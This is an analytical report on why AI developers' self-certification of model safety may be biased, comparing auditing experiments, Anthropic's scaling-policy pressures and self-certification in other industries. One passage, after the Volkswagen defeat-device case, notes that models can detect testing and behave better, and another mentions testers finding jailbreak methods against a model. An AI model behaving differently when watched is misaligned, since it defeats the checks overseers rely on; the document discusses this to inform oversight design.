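Some companies have clearly lied in their accounts. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) discusses Waste Management, an American refuse company that overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. Regulators found that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had conspired to hide the accurate figures. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it invented a test score or hid a test that its model had failed, but none of the disputes in the previous section produced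 evidence of this.

Such lies tend to leave traces, because somebody knows the true figure and has often written it down. Investigators can search for the record, and an employee can report it. But Moore, Tetlock and their co-authors think regulators rely too much on finding such traces. At hearings in 2000, members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission looked for an email or memo proving that consulting fees had corrupted an audit. The accounting industry replied that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. If the auditors believed their opinions, no such memo would exist, however slanted the opinions were.

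### Bias in weighing the evidence

The best-known experiments on this use a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, assigned 98 business students to play either the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew the other side had too. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and earned a reward for a good guess. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the ordinary version, plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 more than the defendants they faced.

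This was an expensive mistake. Each side paid $5,000 in simulated legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement, and the results counted towards the students' grades. Even so, nine of the 26 pairs failed to settle within half an hour.

An earlier version of the experiment tested where the bias came from by telling some participants their side before they read the file and others only after they had read it and guessed the award. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture notes, explains that people should find it easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Participants who knew their side from the start did reach deadlock more often. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this work, concluded that people evaluate the information selectively. A developer's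 staff likewise always know their side before they see the test results.

The effect may be smaller than these studies suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the earlier experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role first were again less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller, and a statistical comparison of the hypotheses favoured there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless called the replication a success, partly because the slanted weighing of legal arguments fully accounted for the difference they saw, but the result is better described as weak support.

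Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested professionals in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of America's four largest accounting firms. Half the auditors were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor. If the role had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred. The auditors also had to say what the correct accounting would be. Those answers leaned the same way, but not by enough to rule out chance.

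This evidence is modest, and so is the effect, but the experiment's conditions were unlikely to produce much bias. The only conflict of interest came from a line of text about an imaginary client. The auditors had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and they signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

The same researchers then tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements. They put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each side, to negotiate the sale of a company. Besides giving public advice, the advisers wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of finance and accounting professors. The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6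 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

If these advisers had only been pretending in public, they would have given an honest figure in private and collected the bonus, but apparently they couldn't. They also had little idea how far off they were. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a further experiment, 57 per cent of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25 per cent were.

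The way the advisers were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Even those on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, leaned towards their client. Each pay group had only about 19 advisers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of pay. But it suggests that a developer's safety staff could lean towards release even without bonuses or shares, because they would still be working for a company that wants to release.

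Asking people to be fair doesn't seem to solve this either. In a study described in *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014), participants investigated a cheating case for either a university or the accused student. They favoured their assigned side despite instructions to be fair and objective. Spamann (2024), reviewing research on lawyers, notes that this kind of bias persists even after people give up the role.

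Not every study of self-serving beliefs has been replicated. *Upset but (almost) correct* (Verrina, 2025) repeated the basic design of a well-known 2015 experiment with a larger sample and did not find the original result. If anything, participants' beliefs leaned the other way. The experiment was not about assigned roles, so the failed replication doesn't directly undermine the lawsuit or auditing studies, but it is a reason not to assume that people always believe whatever suits them.

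The participants in these experiments were not assessing AI models. Developers' staff have weeks to think and colleagues who can object, but they also have far more at stake than a few dollars or a grade. The experiments give good reason to expect errors in the developer's favour, but we can't use them to estimate how large those errors are.

Babcock and her colleagues reduced the bias by asking 23 further pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. The gap between the two sides' guesses shrank to $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected their opponents to have it and thought themselves immune. A developer could adapt the listing exercise with little effort by having its safety team write the best case against release before it reaches a conclusion.

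### Why disclosing the conflict may not help

A developer might answer that everyone knows it has a commercial interest, so readers can make allowances. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this kind of reply with 147 students, who acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of jars of coins after seeing each one for about ten seconds from about three feet away, while advisers could examine the jars closely. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed too high.

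| Adviser's incentive | Average advice (true average $18.16) |
|---|---|
| Paid for accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 |
| Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 |
| Paid for high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 |

Disclosure made the advice worse, and the researchers suggest two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. An adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Estimators discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough, and their guesses were less accurate than when they knew nothing about the conflict.

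Much of this exaggeration was deliberate. Cain's dissertation reports that the advisers also gave private estimates and were paid if these were accurate. Their advice was $3.32 higher than these estimates when the conflict was hidden, and more than $7 higher when it was disclosed. The coin-jar experiment is therefore better evidence about deliberate exaggeration than about sincere bias. In the company-sale experiment, by contrast, the private figures were slanted too.

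The harm to listeners is less certain than the change in the advice. Sunita Sah repeated a study from a later paper in the series, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). A database of replications lists the attempt as successful, but Sah, like the original team, found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. Readers of a system card can also check some of its claims against other evidence, which the estimators could not do. Still, a developer that admits its conflict of interest has not shown that its judgement is more reliable.

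### Moral seduction

Moore, Tetlock and their co-authors use the term "moral seduction" for the gradual build-up of pressures that leads professionals to slant their conclusions, mostly without noticing. They think this explains more bad auditing than outright corruption does.

An auditor might have a client whose accounting practice is only just within the rules. In the first year the auditor allows it. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year both are actively hiding what they have done. The auditor started with a generous reading of an unclear rule and ended up committing fraud without ever setting out to.

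This sequence is a hypothesis, because Moore, Tetlock and their co-authors did not follow real auditors through the four years. Laboratory studies support several parts of it. In these studies, people tend to examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence, and are more willing to approve somebody else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves. People who must justify themselves to a boss or client with known views also tend to gather reasons for agreeing.

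Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 fits the first of these patterns. Checking surprising answers is normal practice, and nobody needs to have intended to bias the result. But if a developer rechecks only the worrying answers, its corrections can only make the result more reassuring.

AI developers may also be prone to err in their own favour step by step, because they release models so often. Suppose a company has judged one model to be just below a threshold, and its successor is only slightly better. Deciding that the successor is above the threshold would raise awkward questions about the first decision, so it is easier to decide that the new model is just below it too.

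Auditors generally reject this description of themselves. An accounting industry representative told the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000 that auditors would never let their own finances influence them. He may well have been sincere, but the advisers in the company-sale experiment were also poor judges of their own bias.

### Pressure on where to draw the line

A developer can read its evidence without bias and still release a model that it would have held back if it had no competitors. If a rival will offer something just as dangerous next month, the developer may reason that its own release adds little danger, while it would lose customers and influence by waiting. Competing developers can all reason this way and release models that none of them would have released without the competition.

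Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, describes this pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post written in a personal capacity. He explains that if a model had crossed the old policy's higher thresholds for weapons or automated AI research, Anthropic would have had to protect that model against theft by state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or taking steps that would slow the company down just as much.

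Declaring that a model had crossed one of those lines could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky also thought it would do the public little good, since competitors would carry on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and to declare the company's protections on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wishes it had not been in that position.

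Karnofsky's account of the pressure is more useful than his assurance that Anthropic resisted it. People in the experiments underestimated their own bias, so an insider would probably say the calls were reasonable whether or not they were. METR's agreement with the conclusion about Opus 4.6 gives his assurance some outside support for one model. His account of the pressure is more believable because it was embarrassing for his employer. But he had also been campaigning for about a year to change the policy, and the pressure was one of his main arguments for the change. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), the research organisation GovAI also describes the old policy as giving Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

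In this case the competitive pressure and the bias in weighing evidence were connected. Competition meant that a pause would badly hurt the company, and the policy made a pause depend on a factual finding, so the pressure to avoid a pause fell on the people making that finding. The evidence was also inconclusive enough that a company could defend either answer. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections because it could not show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite further work that included a large randomised trial.

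Karnofsky expects Anthropic's risk reports to be more honest now that it has dropped the commitment to pause, because the company no longer penalises itself so heavily for admitting that a risk is high. That seems plausible, but the pressure to understate a risk is lower because the company can now go ahead even when it finds that the risk is high, provided it documents its reasons.

Karnofsky's critics doubted that the people deciding this were impartial. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company went public. Karnofsky does not believe that such a policy will lead any frontier developer to slow down significantly unilaterally, and he agrees with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies".

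### What leniency does to a safety determination

A little leniency can make a pass much less informative to the public. The following figures are illustrative and are not estimates of any real developer's record. Suppose that one AI system in ten is unsafe. A careful judge passes 95 per cent of the safe systems and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. A lenient judge passes 99 per cent of the safe systems and 70 per cent of the unsafe ones.

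| Out of 1,000 systems | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems passed (of 900) | 855 | 891 |
| Unsafe systems passed (of 100) | 20 | 70 |
| All systems passed | 875 | 961 |
| Chance that a passed system is unsafe | 2.3% | 7.3% |

A system has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe before anyone judges it. A pass from the careful judge cuts that to 2.3 per cent (20 ÷ 875), while a pass from the lenient judge cuts it only to 7.3 per cent (70 ÷ 961). The risk to the public is the same whether the lenient judge is lying, hopeful or worried about a competitor.

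A fail from the lenient judge is stronger evidence that a system is unsafe than a fail from the careful judge. Of the 39 systems that the lenient judge fails, 30 (77 per cent) are unsafe, compared with 80 of the 125 (64 per cent) that the careful judge fails. So people who suspect a developer of leniency should take its unfavourable findings especially seriously, such as OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as Critical, even if they discount its favourable ones.

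Ten passes in a row would be some evidence that a developer was a lenient judge, but a careful developer could easily have the same record. The lenient judge would pass ten systems in a row about 67 per cent of the time, and the careful judge about 26 per cent of the time.

### Does reputation keep developers honest?

The usual reply is that a developer has too much to lose by certifying a dangerous model, because customers and good researchers would leave and regulators would intervene. People made the same argument about credit rating agencies and auditors.

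The argument is sound when people can soon see mistakes and trace them to whoever made them. A developer whose coding model keeps deleting files will hear about it within days. OpenAI's precautions with Astra, so soon after the Hugging Face breach, may be another example. Karnofsky thinks the prospect of embarrassment gives Anthropic's staff a strong incentive to meet published safety goals, and outsiders can see when a company misses one.

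Reputation works much less well when harm is rare. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each unsafe system that passes has a 1 per cent chance of causing a visible disaster. After judging 1,000 systems, the careful judge would have passed 20 unsafe ones, with an 82 per cent chance of causing no visible disaster (0.99^20). The lenient judge would have passed 70, with a 49 per cent chance of causing none (0.99^70). Frontier developers make far fewer than 1,000 major release decisions, so the public could not learn from disasters alone which developers to trust.

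Reputation is an even weaker check when the harm comes late. If thieves copy a model and misuse it three years later, the managers who approved its security may have left, and the company may be selling a very different product. Moore, Tetlock and their co-authors doubt that such distant and uncertain threats can outweigh the immediate rewards of pleasing a client. They also cite research showing that people choosing between a certain loss now and a chance of a larger one later tend to risk the larger loss. A manager deciding whether to delay a release faces much the same choice.

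Harm can also be hard to attribute to one company. If an attacker used three developers' models and a textbook, it might be impossible to tell which certificate was wrong. Or the public might blame the whole industry for one company's disaster, so that careful developers lose trust too. In either case, the developer that made the mistake bears only part of the reputational damage, and the harm may be far larger than it could pay for.

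Outsiders learn about many mistakes only because the developer reports them. A developer that never looked for a gap like the one in Anthropic's filters, or found one and kept quiet, could keep a better reputation than a developer that reported it.

Even when a company has good reason to protect its reputation, the people making the decision may not. Moore, Tetlock and their co-authors point out that an individual auditor's career can depend on keeping one client happy, regardless of what is best for the firm. Similarly, the manager responsible for a model may get credit for launching it this year, while the harm from a bad safety determination falls later on the company, its competitors and the public.

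## What happened when other industries certified their own products?

Companies certify their own products in many industries. An American carmaker declares that its new model meets federal safety rules and starts selling it, and the maker of an electric kettle does much the same in Europe. Some of these arrangements have worked fairly well for decades, while others have failed badly. The successes and failures differ mostly in who wrote the standard, who did the testing, and who could check the result afterwards.

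### Claims that nobody verified

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than comparable ones. By 2009 more than 2,400 manufacturers were using it on over 40,000 models. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy set efficiency requirements for each kind of product. Manufacturers supplied the efficiency figures for their own products, and in most categories they did not need independent test results.

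The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the Energy Star programme with false applications. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators invented four manufacturers, set up websites for them, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist. The programme approved 15, rejected two, and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes, and it also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. EPA officials thought that probably nobody had read the clock's description, because the energy figures had passed an automated plausibility check. Real companies tried to buy from two of the invented firms after finding them on the Energy Star website.

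Only four of the 20 products belonged to categories that required outside verification. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after contacting the laboratory that had supposedly tested it and learning that it had not. They also rejected a light bulb that had no certificate from an accredited laboratory. In two other cases, they relied on the applicant's word. When the investigators left out the safety file number for an air cleaner, officials only asked them by email whether it met the standard, and accepted their answer. Officials also questioned a claim that a dehumidifier was 20 per cent more efficient than any rival, but approved it when its "maker" confirmed the figure.

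GAO's test showed that the programme would seldom catch false claims at the application stage. It could not show how many real manufacturers were lying, and GAO did not test the checks that came later. Companies have the equipment to test their rivals' products and a good reason to publicise a failure, and some did test them and report suspicious ones. After competitors complained about LG's refrigerators, the Department of Energy challenged the company's testing methods and eventually ordered the label removed from some models.

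The agencies made approval stricter after the investigation, as Graham reported in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*. Since 2011, manufacturers have had to get their products tested by a recognised laboratory and certified by an outside body before using the label. The certifiers also retest a share of the models each year. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifier, but a second laboratory can expose a lenient certifier by testing the same refrigerator.

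American food law requires less. Since 1958 companies have needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new food additives, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe for its intended use. Congress meant this exemption for ingredients such as oil and vinegar. But the FDA lets manufacturers decide for themselves that an ingredient qualifies, even if it is a new chemical, and they do not have to tell the agency. The legal standard is a "reasonable certainty" among competent scientists that the substance is not harmful, which leaves a lot to judgement.

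A manufacturer can choose to send the FDA a notice explaining why it considers an ingredient safe. If the agency questions that reasoning, the manufacturer can withdraw the notice and sell the ingredient anyway, as *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) explains. The paper cites an estimate that companies have secretly made at least 1,000 decisions that an ingredient was safe.

Neltner and colleagues examined 451 decisions that companies did report to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22 per cent of them, an employee of a consulting firm selected by the manufacturer made 13 per cent, and expert panels selected by the manufacturers' side made 64 per cent, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013). No independent body chose the experts in any of the 451 cases,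 and one person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, according to Food Packaging Forum (2013).

The FDA responded in 2017 with draft guidance recommending that companies avoid standing panels and keep a panel's organisers from serving on it. Matouskova and colleagues examined 403 notices from 2015 to 2020 and found that none of the panels convened after the draft had followed the guidance. Seven people filled 46 per cent of all the panel seats, and the manufacturer's own employee still made the decision in about 30 per cent of cases.

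These studies show who made the decisions, but not how many of the ingredients are harmful. Nobody has a good estimate of the harm, because the system doesn't produce the information needed for one. The studies also cover only ingredients that companies chose to report, which may well be the ones they were most confident about. Neltner and Maffini worked on both studies, and both have worked for groups that want stricter rules.

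A regulator may not check an ingredient until people have fallen ill. In 2022 the meal company Daily Harvest used tara flour in a lentil and leek dish, and the FDA (2022) counted 393 reports of illness and 133 hospitalisations, with no deaths. Daily Harvest recalled the dish and named tara flour as a possible cause. The FDA (2024) found no evidence that the flour was responsible, but the outbreak led it to review the ingredient, and almost two years later it concluded that there was too little data to consider it generally recognised as safe. These customers fell ill soon enough for someone to suspect the meal, but an additive that slightly raised the risk of disease over 20 years might never attract attention.

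In August 2026 the US health department, HHS, announced a proposed rule that would make notices to the FDA compulsory, including for ingredients already on the market. The public can comment until December 9, 2026. The FDA would learn what is in the food supply, which it often doesn't know now, but companies would still make the safety decisions. They could start selling an ingredient before sending the notice and keep selling it during the FDA's review, according to *Self-GRAS No More* (2026), a briefing by the law firm AGG. The firm also expects a legal challenge. FDA officials repeated in October that the exemption from approval would stay, as Sherman (2026) reported in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*.

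California's law on frontier AI also requires disclosure but not approval. It is still stricter than the food rules, because food companies don't have to tell anyone about a new ingredient.

### Targets that each company set for itself

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls had shown that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's trade association required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

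The codes told companies what to do but did not set the results they had to achieve. For example, a member had to reduce its waste continually, but it chose how much and how. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that it could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to verify it. One member of the association's board described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

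King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with chemical companies outside it. Pollution was falling across the industry, but more slowly among members, as Lenox explained in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). This may be because companies with stubborn pollution problems were keener to join, in which case the programme itself might have done no harm.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, tried to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but should have no other connection with how much its plants pollute. Members' plants produced about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity,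 than comparable plants outside the programme. Nobody can fully test whether the factors have no other connection with pollution, but the result is in the same direction as that of the simpler comparison.

The same two economists found in a companion study that membership substantially reduced accidents. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion is expensive for the plant's owner and attracts public attention, so a company has its own reasons to use good advice on preventing one. Extra emissions mostly harm other people, who may not notice them.

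King and Lenox describe how a programme like this could even make matters worse. Before it existed, outsiders could learn something from how each company responded to public pressure. Once all the members had signed the same codes, they looked alike, and a careless company could point to its membership after an accident as proof of good intentions. AI safety frameworks carry a similar risk, because two companies can publish similar-looking frameworks with thresholds that allow very different levels of danger.

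These findings describe Responsible Care in the 1990s. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that the programme now included outside verification of security. King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, that the more successful programmes of this kind tend to have impartial checks and face a credible threat from campaigners or the government.

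### A test that the product could recognise

Volkswagen deceived regulators for about six years, even though its diesel cars had to meet a numerical government standard. The US EPA limited how much nitrogen oxide a car could emit. Manufacturers tested their cars on a fixed driving cycle in a laboratory and sent the results to the EPA, which issued a certificate. This was stricter than pure self-certification, because the EPA had to approve each model and repeated some of the tests itself.

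Volkswagen wrote software that detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory, using clues such as the speed, the length of the drive and the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road. An honest government laboratory repeating the official test would have got the same false result as Volkswagen.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, discovered the problem by having cars tested on the road. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California in 2013. The two Volkswagens emitted between about 5 and 35 times the legal limit, depending on the route. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The study cost less than $100,000.

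Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. In September 2015, more than a year after the engineers published their results, it admitted what it had done. By then, American regulators were threatening to withhold approval of its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and the scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion.

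When Volkswagen made these cars, American law already allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per car, or roughly $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the EPA's first accusation. Volkswagen most likely risked the fine because it did not expect anyone to test its cars on the road.

An AI developer can run into the same problem without cheating. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better, even though nobody programmed them to. A second team that repeated the developer's tests would then repeat the developer's mistake. A useful check would have to resemble real use so closely that the model could not detect a difference, or measure something the model could not easily control.

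### Declarations backed by purchases and recalls

American carmakers have certified the safety of their own cars since the late 1960s. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, many of which set measurable physical limits, such as the maximum forces on a crash-test dummy in a collision at a given speed. The manufacturer decides how to check that a car complies, then attaches a label certifying that it does, and NHTSA does not approve the car before it goes on sale.

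NHTSA buys some new cars from ordinary dealers, so the manufacturer cannot prepare a special car for the official tests, which contractors carry out. If a car fails, or has a safety defect that no standard covers, the manufacturer must tell its owners and fix the problem free of charge. Fines can exceed $100 million, but a recall of several million cars can cost far more. Manufacturers must also send the government data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims, and drivers can file complaints that anyone can read.

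It is harder to say how much of the improvement in car safety came from this arrangement. European governments approve new types of car before sale, but a fair comparison with Europe would have to allow for differences in roads, speeds and drivers. Government approval does not guarantee safety either. American regulators, relying partly on Boeing's own staff, approved the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed.

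The American system is weakest at catching defects that its standards do not measure. General Motors sold millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position when a driver jolted the key, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. Some of its engineers knew of the problem about a decade before the company began its recall in February 2014. NHTSA had seen complaints and crash reports, and had twice decided against opening a formal investigation. General Motors' compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. The crashes were visible, but no one in authority connected them with the switch for years.

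The European Union relies less on manufacturers to certify their own products when those products are more dangerous. A CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The law sets the general safety requirements, and European standards bodies write the technical details with a good deal of help from industry. The maker of a kettle or a simple wheelchair can assess the product itself, keep the evidence on file and attach the mark. National authorities can later demand the file, test the product and order it off the market. For a pacemaker, an outside organisation called a notified body must examine the device before the manufacturer can use the same mark.

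This division is sensible, but it has problems with both low-risk and high-risk products. Authorities can test only a small share of low-risk products, and they may be unable to punish a seller abroad who posts cheap toys directly to customers. EU law has tried to fix this by requiring many products to have a responsible company inside the EU. Among high-risk products, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body, which it had chosen and paid, certified its quality controls. The company knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials discovered the fraud at an inspection in 2010, after surgeons had reported ruptures.

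If the EU applied the same logic to frontier AI models, they would not qualify for self-declaration, because the catastrophes that lawmakers fear make their risk closer to a pacemaker's than a kettle's. The EU uses the CE mark for AI systems in high-risk applications, but it has separate rules for general-purpose models.

### Companies that inspected each other

American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They had much the same motive as the chemical companies ten years later, because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. But they gave INPO much more power.

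The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) writes performance objectives for running a plant. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies visits each plant, usually for a couple of weeks. The team watches people work, examines records and grades the plant on a five-point scale. INPO does not publish the grades, but it has shared them with the chief executives of the other operators, which has embarrassed those with the lowest grades. The industry runs these inspections, so they are more independent than a company judging itself.

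The operators' mutual insurance company requires them to belong to INPO and uses its inspection grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can close one. King and Lenox note that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Commission, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. They contrast this with Responsible Care, where no third party had to verify or enforce anything.

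Performance improved. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators would have learned from experience anyway. INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found damage that neither INPO nor the Commission's inspectors had caught. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

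AI developers could copy the visits more easily than the conditions that made operators cooperate. In INPO's early years, most nuclear operators were utilities with a monopoly in their own region, so a visiting engineer from another company usually didn't work for a competitor. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. A developer could reasonably worry about what a visiting rival might learn, and the rival might gain from giving it a bad grade.

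### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

| Arrangement | Who set the standard | Who tested | Who could check afterwards | What checks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Star before 2011 | Government | Manufacturer, in most categories | Competitors; government for some products | 15 of 20 invented products approved |
| Self-determined food ingredients | Law sets a general test | Manufacturer or people its side chose | FDA, if it knows of the ingredient | Few independent judgements; harm unknown |
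| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Industry; each company set its targets | Company | Nobody had to | More pollution, fewer accidents |
| Volkswagen diesels | Government | Manufacturer; government repeated some tests | Anyone with portable equipment | Up to 35 times the limit on the road |
| US car safety | Government | Manufacturer | Government, using cars bought from dealers | Many recalls; some defects missed for years |
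| CE mark, low-risk products | EU law and standards bodies | Manufacturer | National authorities | Works less well for direct imports |
| INPO | Industry | Industry teams | Government inspectors | Large improvement; some serious misses |

Self-certification seems to work best when somebody else has written a measurable standard, outsiders can check products cheaply after they go on sale, failures are visible, and the penalties are large enough to matter. Seven cases can't show which of these conditions is most important, particularly since the better arrangements tend to have several of them at once.

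Frontier AI mostly lacks measurable standards written by anyone other than developers, and governments could not fix this just by writing the thresholds themselves. Engineers know from decades of research roughly how much force a human chest can survive, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how much help from a model would make a biological attack likely.

But some parts of the problem are easier to measure. A regulator could require that a skilled team attack a model's protections for a set number of hours without finding a method that defeats them across many harmful requests. OpenAI's testers found six such methods for GPT-5.3-Codex, but no outside rule determined whether that was too many. A second team could check whether a model had resisted attack for the required hours, though that would not establish that the model was safe.

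Outsiders can check some claims cheaply after release. Anyone can pay for access to a public model, which costs much less than buying a car and crashing it. Competitors could also test each other's models, as appliance makers do. But a paying customer receives the model with its protections switched on, so they cannot easily measure what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The developer can also change a model after someone has tested it, and outsiders cannot buy access to a model that stays inside the company.

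Deeper checks require the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. They conclude that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The comparison overstates the scrutiny of food ingredients that companies themselves determine to be safe, but it holds for cars, which NHTSA can buy and crash-test without the manufacturer's permission.

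Some kinds of harm are easier to detect than others. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so investigators have enough crashes to compare car models, even if they sometimes react slowly. AI developers get similar feedback about common faults such as bad code or false medical answers, but almost none about catastrophes, because these are meant never to happen. Near misses could provide some of the missing feedback if companies had to look for and report them. The Hugging Face breach became known partly because the victim was another company, while Anthropic found its own models' attacks only when it searched old records.

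A company that cares only about money will cheat if it gains more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If skipping a safety measure saves $50 million and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter the company. California's law allows at most $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any developer large enough to face its strictest duties. The European Union's penalties are a more serious threat because it can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

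Losing the right to sell can matter more than a fine. Volkswagen finally confessed when regulators threatened to keep its next car models off the market. An AI developer can withdraw a model from its own computers within hours, far faster than a carmaker can repair millions of cars, but it cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

Self-certification could therefore work reasonably well for frequent, measurable faults in models that run on the developer's computers, such as a coding agent deleting files without permission. The government could limit how often this may happen, the developer could declare that its model meets the limit, and inspectors could buy access posing as ordinary customers and run their own tests. But developers' safety frameworks mostly address dangers that are rare and hard to measure, and the car industry's arrangement offers much less reassurance about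 those.

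## What do credit ratings show about checkers paid by those they check?

Hiring an outside checker solves only part of the problem if the company also chooses and pays that checker. Credit rating agencies are the best case for studying this arrangement, because economists have decades of data on their ratings and what happened afterwards.

A company or government that wants to borrow can sell bonds, which are loans split into pieces that investors can trade. Few investors have time to investigate how likely each borrower is to repay them, so rating agencies do it and publish their assessment as a letter grade. The safest bonds get AAA, followed by AA, A and BBB. Investors call anything from BBB- upwards "investment grade" and anything lower "speculative grade", or junk. Most grades also come in plus and minus versions, and each step on this finer scale is called a notch. Moody's, S&P and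 Fitch issued about 95 per cent of the bond ratings outstanding worldwide in 2019, according to *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* (Bush, 2022).

### Why borrowers pay for their own ratings

From 1909 until about 1970, the agencies mostly sold their ratings to investors. But subscribers could photocopy a rating and pass it on, and other investors could learn something about it from how the bond's price moved when subscribers traded. Because so many people used ratings without paying, the agencies struggled to cover the cost of producing them.

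Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, an issuer will pay for a good rating because it can then borrow at a lower interest rate, and the agency can let everyone read the rating for free. Bush points out that the arrangement also gave agencies better information, since issuers were willing to show them confidential documents. Ratings had previously done no better than other measures of risk, because everyone used the same public information.

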